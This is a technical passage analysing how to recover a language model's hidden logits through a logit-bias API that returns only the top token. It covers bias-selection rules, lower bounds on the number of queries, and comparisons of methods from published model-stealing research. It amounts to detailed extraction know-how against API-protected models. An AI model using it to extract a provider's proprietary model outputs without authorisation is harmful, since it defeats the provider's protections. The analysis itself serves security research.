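| 2 | 2.5 and 5 | −0.5 and −2 | reference token | −5 to −2.5 | −10 to −5 |
| 3 | 3.75 and 7.5 | 0.75 and 0.5 | token 1 | −3.75 to −2.5 | −10 to −6.25 |
| 4 | 3.125 and 8.125 | 0.125 and 1.125 | token 2 | −3.75 to −2.5 | −8.125 to −6.25 |

The first query returns token 1. Comparing it with the reference token gives d_1 ≥ −5, and comparing it with token 2 gives d_2 ≤ d_1. The second inequality doesn't yet narrow the interval for token 2, since d_1 could still be 0.

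The reference token wins the second query, so d_1 ≤ −2.5 and d_2 ≤ −5. After two queries, d_1 is between −5 and −2.5, and d_2 is between −10 and −5. Bisecting separately would take three queries to reach the same intervals, two for token 1 and one for token 2. The second query saves one because its reply halves both intervals.

The third query shows why the user keeps the comparisons between biased tokens. Token 1 wins again, which raises its lower limit to −3.75. It also adds an edge from token 1 to token 2 of length 3.75 − 7.5 = −3.75, or in other words

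d_2 ≤ d_1 − 3.75

The user already knows that d_1 is at most −2.5, so d_2 is at most −6.25. On the graph, the direct edge from the reference token to token 2 has length −5, while the path through token 1 has length −2.5 − 3.75 = −6.25 and is now the shortest. The query has shrunk the interval for token 2 even though it returned neither token 2 nor the reference token.

The fourth query is the first to return token 2, which raises the lower limit on its logit to −8.125. Bisecting each token's interval separately would take six queries to make both intervals at least this narrow.

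### The weakness of midpoint biases

Midpoints are the best choice for one token, but they work less well as the batch grows. Suppose the user considers every value in an interval of width w_i equally likely, and treats the gaps as independent. After a midpoint bias, token i has a score spread evenly between −w_i/2 and w_i/2 relative to the reference token. It is therefore below the reference token with probability one half. The reference token wins only if all N tokens are below it, so its winning probability is

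2^(−N)

This is 1 in 4 for two tokens, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and about 5 × 10^−91 for 300.

The user should thus almost never expect the reference token to win, though that reply would halve every interval. As long as only biased tokens have won, the user also cannot rule out that all N gaps are higher by an equal amount, provided that none would rise above 0. If the highest gap in the batch is −3, for example, every interval must remain at least 3 wide until the reference token wins. In the worked example, this was the situation after the first query.

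Large batches also make poor use of the first query. All N intervals start out equal, so all N biases are equal, and the top token is the one with the highest gap. The user learns that its gap is higher than the other N − 1, which may help later, but the query narrows only that token's interval, which a single bisection query would also have done.

Unequal intervals create another problem, since the biased score of a token with a wide interval can land much further above zero. Carlini and colleagues describe it with a pair of tokens, and conclude that the one with the much wider interval is much more likely to be returned. For a single pair the effect is modest. If one interval has width 1 and the other width 10, the narrow token wins with a probability of 26%, the wide token with 49% and the reference token with 25%. However narrow the first interval becomes, the wide token is never more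 than twice as likely to win. (Without the reference token, symmetry would give each of the two a probability of one half.)

The imbalance becomes severe when there are many wide intervals. In a batch with one interval of width 1 and nine of width 10, the narrow token wins only if all nine wide tokens score below it. This happens about 0.16% of the time, while each wide token wins about 11% of the time.

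A token's lower limit stays at −B until the token wins a query. Every path from token i back to the reference token begins with an edge leaving i, and apart from the initial edge of length B, the only edges leaving i come from queries that i won. Since each query has only one winner, a batch of N tokens needs at least N queries before all its lower limits have moved, however the user chooses the biases.

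Later in the search, the reference token's chance of winning is higher than 2^(−N), because the user's uncertainties about the gaps are no longer independent. If the user knows the distances between the N tokens almost exactly, but not how far the whole group lies below the reference token, midpoint biases give all N tokens nearly the same score, and the reference token wins about half the time. Carlini and colleagues found that batches with midpoint biases still needed fewer queries per logit than separate bisection. They improved on the midpoint rule by using smaller biases, which give the reference token a better chance of winning.

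## Choosing biases for a chosen probability of winning

With midpoint biases, the reference token almost never wins a query on a large batch. Carlini and colleagues instead give each of the N other tokens a bias smaller than the midpoint bias, so that the reference token wins with probability 1/(N + 1), an equal share among the N + 1 possible winners. This probability assumes that every value in an interval is equally likely and that the gaps are independent. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

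### The rule and its derivation

The bias for each token is a weighted average of the two ends of its interval, with the sign changed:

b_i = −(1 − c) × alpha_i − c × beta_i

c = (N + 1)^(−1/N)

The number c sets a threshold inside the interval, as a fraction of the interval's width measured from the lower end. The bias would exactly cancel a gap equal to that threshold. Setting c to one half gives the midpoint rule. A larger c moves the threshold towards the upper end, which makes the bias smaller. The reference token's bias is still 0.

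To derive c, write each gap as

d_i = alpha_i + u_i × w_i

where u_i is the gap's position in its interval, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The user considers every value of u_i equally likely. Since beta_i = alpha_i + w_i, the bias equals −alpha_i − c × w_i, and the token's biased score relative to the reference token is

d_i + b_i = (u_i − c) × w_i

The reference token's score is 0, so token i beats it exactly when u_i is greater than c, whatever the width. Each token fails to beat it with probability c, so the probability that all N fail and the reference token wins is c^N. Setting c^N equal to 1/(N + 1) and solving for c gives the rule.

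The table shows the results for several batch sizes. The first bias is the one every token receives when all intervals still run from −100 to 0.

| N | c | First bias | Chance that the reference token wins | The same chance with midpoint biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 42.3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 21.3 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 300 | 0.981 | 1.9 | 1 in 301 | 5 × 10^−91 |

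For one token, the rule is ordinary bisection. For 300 tokens, the first bias is 1.9 instead of 50. Each token then has a 1.9% chance of beating the reference token, so on average between five and six of the 300 beat it, and the interface returns the highest of them.

### What the rule balances

The rule fixes only the reference token's winning probability. If all the intervals have the same width, the other N tokens share the remaining probability equally by symmetry, and all N + 1 tokens are equally likely to win.

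Tokens with wider intervals still win more often. The table shows the winning probabilities for two tokens whose intervals have widths 1 and 3.

| Biases | Reference token | Token with width 1 | Token with width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.458 |
| c = 0.577 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.393 |

Under the new rule, each of the two tokens has a 42% chance of beating the reference token. When both beat it, the one with the higher score wins. This is usually the wide token, because its score can reach 1.27, while the narrow token's can't exceed 0.42.

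The improvement is larger in the earlier batch of ten, with one interval of width 1 and nine of width 10. The new rule raises the narrow token's probability of winning from 0.16% to 2.8% and the reference token's from 0.1% to 9.1%. Each wide token wins 9.8% of the time. The narrow token is still well below an equal share of 9.1%, and the shortfall is worse in larger batches. With one very narrow interval and 299 wide ones of equal width, the narrow token wins about once in 16,000 queries.

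Carlini and colleagues therefore claim only that their biases bring the winning probabilities closer to equal. They choose the reference token for the exact guarantee because its interval is the narrowest, with a width of zero.

### Why smaller biases help

Replies to midpoint biases are almost as unpredictable as replies under the new rule, so predictability doesn't explain why midpoint biases work badly. One bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities, and a reply with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits. In the first query on 300 tokens with equal intervals, midpoint biases make 300 replies almost equally likely, so each carries about 8.229 bits. The new rule makes 301 replies equally likely, so each carries 8.234 bits.

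The two rules differ in how much of that information narrows the intervals. Under either rule, all the biases are equal in this first query, so the interface returns either the reference token or the token with the highest gap among the other 300. If a token wins with the midpoint bias of 50, its gap must be above −50, which halves its interval and accounts for one bit. The other 7.2 bits come from learning that its gap is higher than those of the other 299 tokens. If a token wins with a bias of 1.9, its gap must be above −1.9. This shrinks its interval to the top 1.9% of its former width and accounts for 5.7 bits, while the comparisons with other tokens account for the remaining 2.5.

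With midpoint biases, the reply proves only that the highest of 300 evenly spread gaps is above −50. A user could guess that this gap is probably close to 0, but the intervals record only what the replies prove.

A win for the reference token also removes the top 1.9% of each of the 300 intervals. This gives only 0.027 bits per token, but the total over 300 tokens is 8.23 bits, which is all the information in the reply.

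Each later win also leaves at most the top 1.9% of the winner's current interval, so two wins can narrow an interval from a width of 100 to 0.036. Two wins with midpoint biases would guarantee only a reduction to 25.

Comparisons between tokens become more useful in later rounds, once the widths differ. Suppose token k wins and token j loses. The reply proves that d_j ≤ d_k + b_k − b_j. Putting in the highest possible value of d_k and the two biases gives a new upper limit for token j:

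beta_j − (1 − c) × (w_j − w_k)

If token k has the narrower interval, the upper limit for token j drops immediately. If token k has the wider interval, the formula gives a limit above beta_j, so the comparison doesn't lower token j's upper limit yet.

When a narrow token wins, midpoint biases lower the limit by half the difference in widths, which is more than the new rule does, but they make these wins much rarer. In the batch of ten above, a win for the narrow token trims every wide interval by 4.5 with midpoint biases and by 1.9 with the new rule. Weighted by how often the narrow token wins, the average trim per query is 0.007 with midpoint biases and 0.053 with the new rule. Carlini and colleagues give a similar explanation of why midpoint biases are weak. Narrow tokens rarely win, so the user rarely learns that such a token's logit is above another's by at least a known amount.

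### The two-token example again

With only two tokens, there is little room for improvement. The table repeats the earlier example with c = 0.577. The true gaps are −3 and −7, both initially known to lie between −10 and 0, and scores are again relative to the reference token.

| Query | Biases on tokens 1 and 2 | Biased scores of tokens 1 and 2 | Winner | Interval for d_1 | Interval for d_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
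| 1 | 4.23 and 4.23 | 1.23 and −2.77 | token 1 | −4.23 to 0 | −10 to 0 |
| 2 | 1.79 and 4.23 | −1.21 and −2.77 | reference token | −4.23 to −1.79 | −10 to −4.23 |
| 3 | 2.82 and 6.67 | −0.18 and −0.33 | reference token | −4.23 to −2.82 | −10 to −6.67 |
| 4 | 3.41 and 8.08 | 0.41 and 1.08 | token 2 | −4.23 to −2.82 | −8.08 to −6.67 |

With the new rule, the reference token wins twice instead of once, and both final intervals have a width of 1.41. After the same number of queries, midpoint biases gave a slightly narrower interval for token 1 (1.25) and a wider one for token 2 (1.88). The product of the two widths falls from 2.34 to 1.98, a gain of about a quarter of a bit over four queries.

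### Beliefs that are not uniform

Real logits aren't spread evenly between −100 and 0, but Carlini and colleagues assume they are when analyzing the minimum number of queries any method could need. They call this their main unrealistic assumption. They suggest that most logits more plausibly come from a distribution with a single peak and few extreme values, and leave methods that use such a distribution to future work. The README of their supplementary code, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes a script for examining the distribution of logits in several open models. According to the README, the Pythia models seem to be an outlier, with very low probabilities for their least likely tokens.

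The original rule still works when the uniform belief is wrong. Suppose the highest gap in a batch of 300 is −10 and every interval starts as −100 to 0. The reference token wins the first five queries, and each win multiplies all the widths by 0.981, which brings the upper limits down to −9.1. The sixth query uses a bias of 10.8, and the token with a gap of −10 wins, so its gap must be between −10.8 and −9.1. Under the uniform belief, the probability of the reference token winning five times in a row was about one in 2.5 trillion, so the replies show that the belief was wrong. The wrong belief adds only a few queries in total for the whole batch.

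A user with a better belief can skip some of these steps. The derivation above needs each token to fall short of the reference token with probability c, and any continuous distribution has a value with this property. It is called the c-quantile, the value that the gap stays below with probability c. The general rule is

b_i = −(c-quantile of d_i)

If the gaps are independent, the reference token again wins with probability c^N = 1/(N + 1). The c-quantile of a uniform distribution from alpha_i to beta_i is alpha_i + c × w_i, which gives the original rule.

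For a normal distribution and N = 300, the c-quantile is about 2.08 standard deviations above the mean. If the user expects gaps around −20 with a standard deviation of 4, the first bias is 20 − 2.08 × 4, or 11.7. The uniform rule would start at 1.9 and reach a bias this large on its seventh query, if the reference token won the first six.

After some replies, the user knows that the gap lies between alpha_i and beta_i and should take the quantile within that interval. Let F_i(x) be the chance, under the original belief, that the gap is below x. The threshold t_i then satisfies

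F_i(t_i) = (1 − c) × F_i(alpha_i) + c × F_i(beta_i)

and the bias is −t_i. This is the original rule applied to probabilities instead of to the gaps themselves. In the normal example, if the reference token wins the first query, the next bias is 12.9.

A wrong belief can waste queries, but the interval will still be correct, because the belief affects only the choice of biases. The inequalities that determine the interval come from the replies and hold whatever the user believed.

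The waste can be large when the user is wrong about all the tokens in the same direction. Suppose the normal belief above has the right standard deviation, but the true mean is −16 instead of −20. About 14% of the tokens then beat the reference token at a bias of 11.7, so with 300 tokens the reference token practically never wins, as with midpoint biases. If the true mean is −24, the reference token wins about 73% of the time. An error of one standard deviation hardly matters when N = 1, but it greatly changes the chance that the reference token beats all 300 tokens.

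### Biases for any set of winning probabilities

The rule sets one winning probability. Can the user choose all of them? Let π_i be the desired winning probability of token i, with all N + 1 values positive and adding up to 1. The task is to find biases for which

P(d_i + b_i is the highest biased score) = π_i

for every token, where P refers to the user's belief about the gaps and the reference token's bias stays at 0.

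Economists call this problem demand inversion. *Yogurts Choose Consumers?* (Bonnet, Galichon and colleagues, 2021) describes consumers who each choose the alternative with the highest utility. In the simplest models, that utility is the sum of a systematic part, which is the same for everyone, and a random part, which varies between consumers. The economist observes each product's market share and looks for systematic utilities that would produce those shares. In the logit problem, the bias corresponds to the systematic utility, the unknown gap to the random part, and the winning probability to the market share. The reference token corresponds to a default alternative whose systematic utility the economist sets to zero.

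The problem also belongs to semi-discrete optimal transport, which studies how to assign a continuous distribution to a finite number of points at the lowest cost, with a fixed amount going to each point. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) treats the consumers who choose one product as the region assigned to one point. In the logit problem, each region contains the combinations of gaps for which a particular token wins.

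In the standard version of the transport problem, each point has a weight, and every location goes to the point for which the squared distance minus the weight is smallest. The resulting regions are called power cells. The winning regions of tokens are power cells too. Treat the N gaps as coordinates, place the reference token at the origin, and place token i one unit along axis i. If |d| is the distance from the origin to a set of gaps, then its squared distance to token i is

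|d|² − 2d_i + 1

The term |d|² is the same for all tokens, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The token with the smallest squared distance minus weight is therefore the one with the highest d_i + b_i, where b_i = (w_i − 1)/2, w_i is the weight of token i, and the reference token has weight 0.

Theorems about power cells therefore apply directly. *A numerical algorithm for L2 semi-discrete optimal transport in 3D* (2014) states that suitable weights exist for any distribution with a density and any choice of amounts for the cells to hold. *Partial Optimal Transport for a Constant-Volume Lagrangian Mesh with Free Boundaries* (2021) adds that when every cell must have a positive volume, the weights are unique up to a constant added to all of them. Fixing the reference token's bias at 0 determines this constant. In economics, Bonnet and colleagues credit Berry (1994) with a complete argument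 for existence, and for uniqueness under continuity conditions.

A single function shows why the biases exist. Let G(b) be the average of the highest biased score over the user's belief:

G(b) = average of max(0, d_1 + b_1, ..., d_N + b_N)

If the user raises b_i by a tiny amount, the highest score rises by the same amount when token i is the winner and doesn't change otherwise. The slope of G with respect to b_i is therefore the winning probability of token i. Now consider

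K(b) = π_1 b_1 + ... + π_N b_N − G(b)

The slope of K with respect to b_i is π_i minus token i's current probability of winning, so all the slopes are zero exactly when every token has the desired probability. Because G is convex, any local maximum of K is also a global maximum. As the biases move further apart, their weighted average falls further below the largest bias, while G stays within a bounded distance of the largest bias. K therefore falls without limit in every direction, so it reaches its maximum at finite biases.

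*Inverting Laguerre tessellations* (2024) similarly shows that weights give cells their prescribed volumes if and only if they maximise such a function. *A General Method for Demand Inversion* (2018) also turns the economic problem into convex optimisation without constraints on the utilities.

When all the desired probabilities are positive, the required biases are within the interface's allowed range of 0 to B. The reference token can win only if each token i has a bias below −alpha_i, and token i can win only if its own bias is above −beta_i. Each bias must therefore lie between −beta_i and −alpha_i, which is within the allowed range.

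Whether a suitable bias exists, and whether it is unique, depends on the user's belief about the gaps. If the user thinks that a gap is either exactly −2 or exactly −5, with equal probability, no bias gives the token a one-third chance of winning (unless a tie is broken at random). The density requirement rules out such cases. Uniqueness fails if the belief has an empty region in the middle. Suppose a gap lies between −10 and −8 or between −2 and 0, with equal probability. Any bias between 2 and 8 then gives the token a one-half chance of winning. Bonnet and colleagues show that when there are several solutions, there is a lowest and a highest one (here 2 and 8), and that matching algorithms can find both. Neither problem arises with a uniform belief over intervals.

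For the two tokens with widths 1 and 3, exactly one pair of biases therefore makes all three replies equally likely. These biases place the narrow token's threshold 52.9% of the way up its interval and the wide token's 63.0% of the way up, while the original rule uses 57.7% for both. The narrow token's bias is 0.05 higher than under the original rule, and the wide token's is 0.16 lower.

To compute such biases for a larger batch, the user can start from the rule of Carlini and colleagues, calculate each token's winning probability, then lower the biases of tokens that win too often and raise those of tokens that win too rarely. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) illustrates this kind of adjustment for cells in a plane, where changing the weights moves the walls between neighbouring cells without rotating them. If the gaps are independent, the calculation is manageable even for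 300 tokens, because the winning probability of token i is a one-dimensional integral over its score x of the density of x times the probability that every other token scores below x.

### Three alternatives without published results

Carlini and colleagues name three other ways to balance the replies but report no results for them. Chen and Gong don't report any either, because in their experiments they bisect each token separately against the unbiased winner.

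One alternative is to tune c. A higher c makes the reference token win more often and gives a tighter interval to any other token that wins. The table shows this trade-off for the first query on 300 tokens with equal intervals. Its last column gives the average number of bits that narrow the intervals without later comparisons.

| c | Chance that the reference token wins | Share of the winner's interval that remains if another token wins | Average information in a reply | Part that narrows intervals immediately |
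|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 50% | 8.23 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.981 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 8.23 bits | 5.74 bits |
| 0.993 | 12% | 0.7% | 7.76 bits | 6.66 bits |
| 0.998 | 55% | 0.2% | 4.71 bits | 4.52 bits |

The value of c that makes all replies equally likely gives the most information, but a value of about 0.993 puts almost one more bit into the intervals in this first query. That may not reduce the total number of queries, because it gives up comparisons that might have become useful later. The best c could also change during the search, as the widths become unequal and earlier comparisons accumulate.

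The user could also set the biases of tokens that the interface has not yet returned slightly higher than the usual rule gives, because a token keeps its original lower limit of −B until it wins. However, a win at a higher bias gives a weaker lower limit. If a token wins with a bias of 3, its gap is at least −3, while the same win with a bias of 2 would have shown that it is at least −2. Tokens that have not won also tend to have the widest intervals, and such tokens already win more than their equal share. Raising their biases further would make the replies to a single query less balanced, even if it spread the wins more evenly over the whole search.

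The most thorough alternative is to use everything that can be inferred from the replies, some of which the intervals leave out. In the two-token example, the user can infer from the first reply that d_2 ≤ d_1 and d_1 ≥ −4.23. The rule sets the biases for the second query without using d_2 ≤ d_1, and they are therefore meant to give the reference token a one-third chance of winning. If the user considers all combinations of gaps that satisfy both inequalities equally likely, the actual probabilities of winning are 42% for the reference token, 36% for token 1 and 22% for token 2.

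Biases of 1.92 and 5.18, instead of 1.79 and 4.23, would divide the remaining combinations into three equal parts. The reference token would still win, but we would then know that d_1 ≤ −1.92 and d_2 ≤ −5.18, both tighter limits than before. The existence theorem also applies here, because it doesn't require the gaps to be independent.

The computation is difficult. With two tokens the parts are areas in a plane, but with 300 they are volumes in 300 dimensions, and the one-dimensional integrals no longer work because the gaps depend on each other. The user would have to draw many random combinations that satisfy all the inequalities and estimate the winning probabilities from them. With a finite number of draws, the estimate of G has corners where its slope jumps. *Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2021) smooths functions of this kind with models of random choice, which makes them easier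 to optimise. Carlini and colleagues also mention a compromise that takes less computation, dividing a simpler region that contains all the remaining combinations. The intervals form such a region, and the one-dimensional integrals are enough for it.

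## How the methods compare in queries and precision

Carlini and colleagues measured six of the methods described so far. Three use log-probabilities, and the other three use only the top token. For each method, they reported the average precision of the recovered logits, in bits, and the number of queries per logit. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

| Method | Reply | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Bits per query | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
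|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | 5 log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 | 92 | 25,000 |
| K logits from K log-probabilities | 5 log-probabilities | 11.5 | 0.64 | 18 | 64,000 |
| Biases of 0 or −1 | 1 log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 100,000 |
| Bisection | token only | 7.2 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 1,000,000 |
| Midpoint biases | token only | 15.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 540,000 |
| 1/(N+1) rule | token only | 18.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 370,000 |

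The best method for an interface that returns only a token needs about 15 times as many queries as the best method for one that returns five log-probabilities, and its results are 5 bits less precise. Most of this difference comes from how much information each reply contains. The reference-token method uses the five log-probabilities in each reply to calculate four gaps, each to 23 bits. A token's identity provides far less information, even when the interface could have returned any of hundreds of tokens.

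In theory, recovering K logits from K log-probabilities takes 0.20 queries per logit. In the test, it took more than three times as many and had half the precision of the reference-token method, because of the cancellation and repeated queries described earlier. The method with biases of 0 or −1 used one query per logit, as the theory predicts, but was the least precise of the six.

The three token-only methods are easy to rank, because each improvement raised the precision and lowered the number of queries. The sizes of the improvements are harder to compare, because the methods stopped at different precisions. At one query per extra bit, raising bisection's precision from 7.2 bits to 18 would increase its queries per logit from 10 to 20.8, or about 2.1 million queries for the whole vocabulary. At equal precision, the 1/(N+1) rule therefore needs five to six times fewer queries than bisection,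 although their query counts in the table differ by a factor of only 2.7.

Bisection can still finish sooner if the service accepts many calls at once. If all its searches run in parallel, the user waits for only 10 replies in a row, or 21 at the higher precision. Under the 1/(N+1) rule, a batch of 300 tokens at 3.7 queries per logit takes 1,110 queries one after another. At one second per call, that is 18.5 minutes, compared with 10 to 21 seconds for bisection. Once the user knows the reference token, no query in the reference-token method depends on an earlier reply, so all 25,000 can run at once. If the provider limits calls per minute, the total number of queries matters more than the number that must run in sequence.

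### How the figures were obtained

Carlini and colleagues don't name the model, prompts or batch size behind these six results, but their code gives some clues. According to the README of the *Supplementary code for Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the token-only methods run on a list of known logits, without calling any interface. By default, the program tries several methods on a small list of random numbers. For the methods that read log-probabilities, the code emulates OpenAI's interface on a local model.

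The token-only figures therefore probably come from simulations in which every reply was correct. The README doesn't connect the published figures to a particular model either. Without the batch size, nobody can tell how much of the improvement over bisection comes from large batches rather than the choice of biases.

### What a bit of precision means

The paper defines precision only as the average number of "bits of agreement" between the true and recovered logits. It does not specify what the error is measured relative to, which affects any comparison with a theoretical limit.

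One reading measures the error in logit units, so a typical error of ε gives log2(1/ε) bits of precision. Carlini and colleagues use this reading when they calculate their lower limit, substituting the number of bits for log2(1/ε). The other reading measures the error relative to the starting range B, which gives log2(B/ε) bits, the number of times the search has halved the range. For B = 100, the two readings differ by log2(100), or 6.6 bits.

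| Reported bits | Error if bits = log2(1/ε) | Error if bits = log2(100/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 0.0068 | 0.68 |
| 15.7 | 0.000019 | 0.0019 |
| 18.0 | 0.0000038 | 0.00038 |
| 23.0 | 0.00000012 | 0.000012 |

Bisection's error is easy to calculate, so it can be used to check the two readings. Ten halvings of a range of 100 leave an interval 0.098 wide. Its midpoint is at most 0.049 from the true gap, and 0.024 away on average if every value is equally likely. The first reading would require an average error of 0.0068, which is smaller than ten halvings can achieve. Under the second reading, the error would be 0.68, about 14 times the largest error that ten halvings allow.

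So neither reading fits a starting range of 100. The first would fit a narrower starting range, since ten halvings of a range of 28 leave an average error of 0.0068, or 7.2 bits. A range of that size is plausible for a simulation, but the paper doesn't report one. Carlini and colleagues may instead have counted how many leading binary digits of each logit were correct. By that count, a gap of −7 with an error of 0.049 would be correct to about 7.2 bits, but the result would then depend on the size of the logits as well as on the method.

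The figure of 23.0 bits for the reference-token method supports the other reading. With a bias of 100, rounding the reference token's log-probability to float32 can cause an error of about 0.000004. An average error of 0.00000012 would therefore require smaller biases or more precise numbers, while one of 0.000012 would not. Because the evidence is inconclusive, the comparison below uses both readings.

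### The fewest queries any token-only method could need

Carlini and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to every token-only method by counting possible replies. A query on N tokens and the reference token can return any of N + 1 tokens, so t queries can produce at most (N + 1)^t different sequences of replies, even if each query depends on the replies before it.

Suppose the user wants to place each of N gaps in an interval of width ε. The starting range of each gap contains B/ε such intervals, so there are (B/ε)^N combinations to tell apart. A method can't distinguish more combinations than there are sequences of replies, which means that

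(N + 1)^t ≥ (B/ε)^N

Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives the number of queries per logit:

t/N ≥ log2(B/ε) / log2(N + 1)

The numerator is the information needed for one logit, and the denominator is the most information that one reply can carry. At N = 300 this maximum is 8.23 bits. At N = 1 it is 1 bit, so the formula gives log2(B/ε), the number of queries bisection needs.

The paper divides by log2(N) instead of log2(N + 1). This hardly matters for 300 tokens, but it would mean dividing by zero for one token. With B = 100 and N = 300, Carlini and colleagues get

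0.81 + 0.12 × log2(1/ε)

queries per logit, which is 1.53 for 6 bits and 3.57 for 23 bits. Their proof also counts values spaced ε apart. If an error of ε in either direction is acceptable, the values can be 2ε apart, which saves 1 bit, or 0.12 queries per logit.

The count of N + 1 possible replies applies once the user knows the 301 most likely tokens in order. Before then, a user who lowers the most likely tokens can make a token outside the batch win, and that token might be any of 100,000. With a cap of 300 biased tokens, an unbiased winner must be one of the 301 most likely, so a user who knows their order can always predict it from the choice of biases. Finding the order reveals at most about 5,000 bits, compared with the 2.5 million needed to recover 100,000 logits to 18 bits from a range of 100.

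The limit also applies to the mean precision reported in the table, even though the formula requires every gap to reach the same precision. A user could narrow some intervals more than others, but the average number of halvings per gap still can't exceed the information in the replies divided by the number of gaps.

### How close the best method comes

The next table compares the three token-only methods with this limit, assuming N = 300 and a starting range of 100. The factor is the measured number of queries divided by the minimum.

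| Method | Measured queries per logit | Minimum if bits = log2(1/ε) | Factor | Minimum if bits = log2(100/ε) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10.0 | 1.68 | 5.9 | 0.87 | 11.4 |
| Midpoint biases | 5.4 | 2.71 | 2.0 | 1.91 | 2.8 |
| 1/(N+1) rule | 3.7 | 2.99 | 1.2 | 2.19 | 1.7 |

Carlini and colleagues say that their best method is within a factor of two of optimal, which is true under both readings. They also say it needs about one more query per logit than the minimum. The difference is 0.7 queries per logit under the first reading and 1.5 under the second.

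The first reading can't be combined with a range of 100, though, because bisection would then have gained 6.6 + 7.2 = 13.8 bits from ten yes-or-no replies, which can provide at most ten bits. If the starting range was 28 and the reported precision reflects the average error, 18 bits of precision corresponds to 20.8 halvings. The minimum is then 2.5 queries per logit, and the factor is 1.5.

Smaller batches raise the minimum number of queries because each reply carries less information, so the method comes closer to that minimum. The batch size is unknown, but it must be large enough for 3.7 queries per logit to give the reported precision. That requires batches of at least about 30 tokens under the second reading, or about 100 tokens under the first reading with a range of 100.

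The factor of two also depends on the cap on biased tokens. If an interface let users bias the whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at once, a reply could carry up to 16.6 bits, which would halve the minimum number of queries. The measured 3.7 queries would then be 2.5 or 3.4 times the minimum, depending on the reading. This comparison is unfair to a method designed for at most 300 biases, but it shows that a provider's cap on biased tokens accounts for some of the queries needed.

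A better token-only method may not be able to get all the way to the minimum number of queries. That minimum assumes that every reply carries the full 8.23 bits and that all of this information narrows the intervals. The previous section showed that, even after many queries, there are biases that make all N + 1 replies equally likely. But a reply can rule out many combinations of gaps without narrowing any single interval much. For example, a user may know the distances between the tokens of a batch but not how far the whole batch lies below the reference token. Carlini and colleagues prove that no method can go below the minimum, but they don't show that any method can reach it.

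### Real logits may need less information

The minimum number of queries applies to logits that are independent and spread evenly between −B and 0. Real logits are distributed differently, so a method that exploits their actual distribution could need fewer queries.

An uneven distribution of gaps lowers the minimum number of queries only modestly at high precision. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier example, specifying one takes as much information as specifying a value from a uniform range 16.5 wide. That is 2.6 bits less than for a range of 100, which saves 0.32 queries per logit at N = 300. For an error of 2^−18, the minimum falls from 2.99 to 2.68 queries per logit, and the measured 3.7 is 1.4 times this lower minimum. The saving is 2.6 bits at any target precision, so it is a larger share of the total queries for a user who needs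 only rough estimates.

A user could save many more queries by exploiting the dependence between logits. The model computes all its logits from only h hidden numbers, so they can't vary freely. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* describes how a user can first collect h linearly independent outputs, which determine every combination of logits the model can produce. For each new prompt, the user then measures only h logits and calculates the rest. With h = 4,096, five log-probabilities per reply and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the paper estimates that this takes 800 queries per prompt instead of 20,000.

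The same shortcut would help a token-only method. At 3.7 queries per logit, measuring 4,096 logits takes about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000, which is far below the minimum of about 300,000 for independent logits under the first reading. Calculating the remaining logits can magnify errors in the measured ones, so the user might need to measure those more precisely. The larger obstacle is that the user must first recover 4,096 complete sets of logits without the shortcut, at about 370,000 queries each. The shortcut therefore saves queries only for someone who needs more sets than that. For the first few prompts sent to an unknown model, the user can't use the dependence between logits, so assuming independence does less harm.

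### Other estimates and later work

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs* also estimates how many queries bisection needs, and its estimate is lower than the measured number even though it assumes greater precision. For 100,000 tokens, a range of 100 and an error of 0.000001, the paper gives 800,000 queries. That is 8 queries per token, the base-10 logarithm of 100/0.000001. Bisection needs the base-2 logarithm, which is 26.6, so each token takes 27 queries and the total is 2.7 million. Morris and colleagues correctly give the number of queries as the vocabulary size times the number of bits needed for the desired precision.

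The uncorrected figure of 800,000 queries for an error of one in a million would mean that bisection uses only about twice as many queries as the 1/(N+1) rule. With the corrected figure of 2.7 million, it uses about seven times as many, for a precision only 2 bits higher under the first reading.

Chen and Gong later developed a token-only method that recovers two original logits exactly, including their common shift, in at most 52 queries. Two of these select the tokens, and the other 50 have only two possible replies each. At 26 queries per logit, this is much slower than the 1/(N+1) rule, but the user needs only one original logit to find the common shift for the whole vocabulary. The method therefore complements those in the table, which recover gaps between logits.

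Krystof Mitka (2024) directly challenges the figure of 3.7 in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, which has the same title as the paper by Carlini and colleagues. In the abstract, Mitka describes a new algorithm that recovers all the logits from biases alone and calls it the state of the art. Mitka also analyses lower limits for this class of algorithms and tests the new one in numerical experiments. The abstract gives no precision or number of queries per logit, so it doesn't show how much the algorithm improves on 3.7. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the six original measurements.

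## When the token is sampled at random

The token-only methods described so far rely on greedy decoding, in which each reply shows an inequality between biased scores. At temperatures above 0, the model samples at random and can return a token with a lower score. In the toy vocabulary, a bias of 2 puts "midnight" ahead of "time", but at T = 1 the model still returns "time" in 37% of draws. A user who treated that reply as greedy would conclude that the gap of "midnight" is at most −2, when it is really −1.5. Bisection would then search the wrong half of the interval and never return to the right one. To avoid this, the user has to repeat the query and estimate the gap from how often each token appears.

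### From a frequency to a gap

Suppose the user raises tokens i and j so far above the rest that the other tokens have almost no probability. The two biases can differ. The model then draws token i with probability

p = σ((z_i − z_j + b_i − b_j) / T)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. This is the log-odds rule with a single competitor. The probability is one half when the two biased scores are equal, and approaches 0 or 1 as they move apart.

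If token i makes up a fraction f of the draws, the user can put f in place of p and solve for the gap:

z_i − z_j ≈ T × log(f / (1 − f)) − (b_i − b_j)

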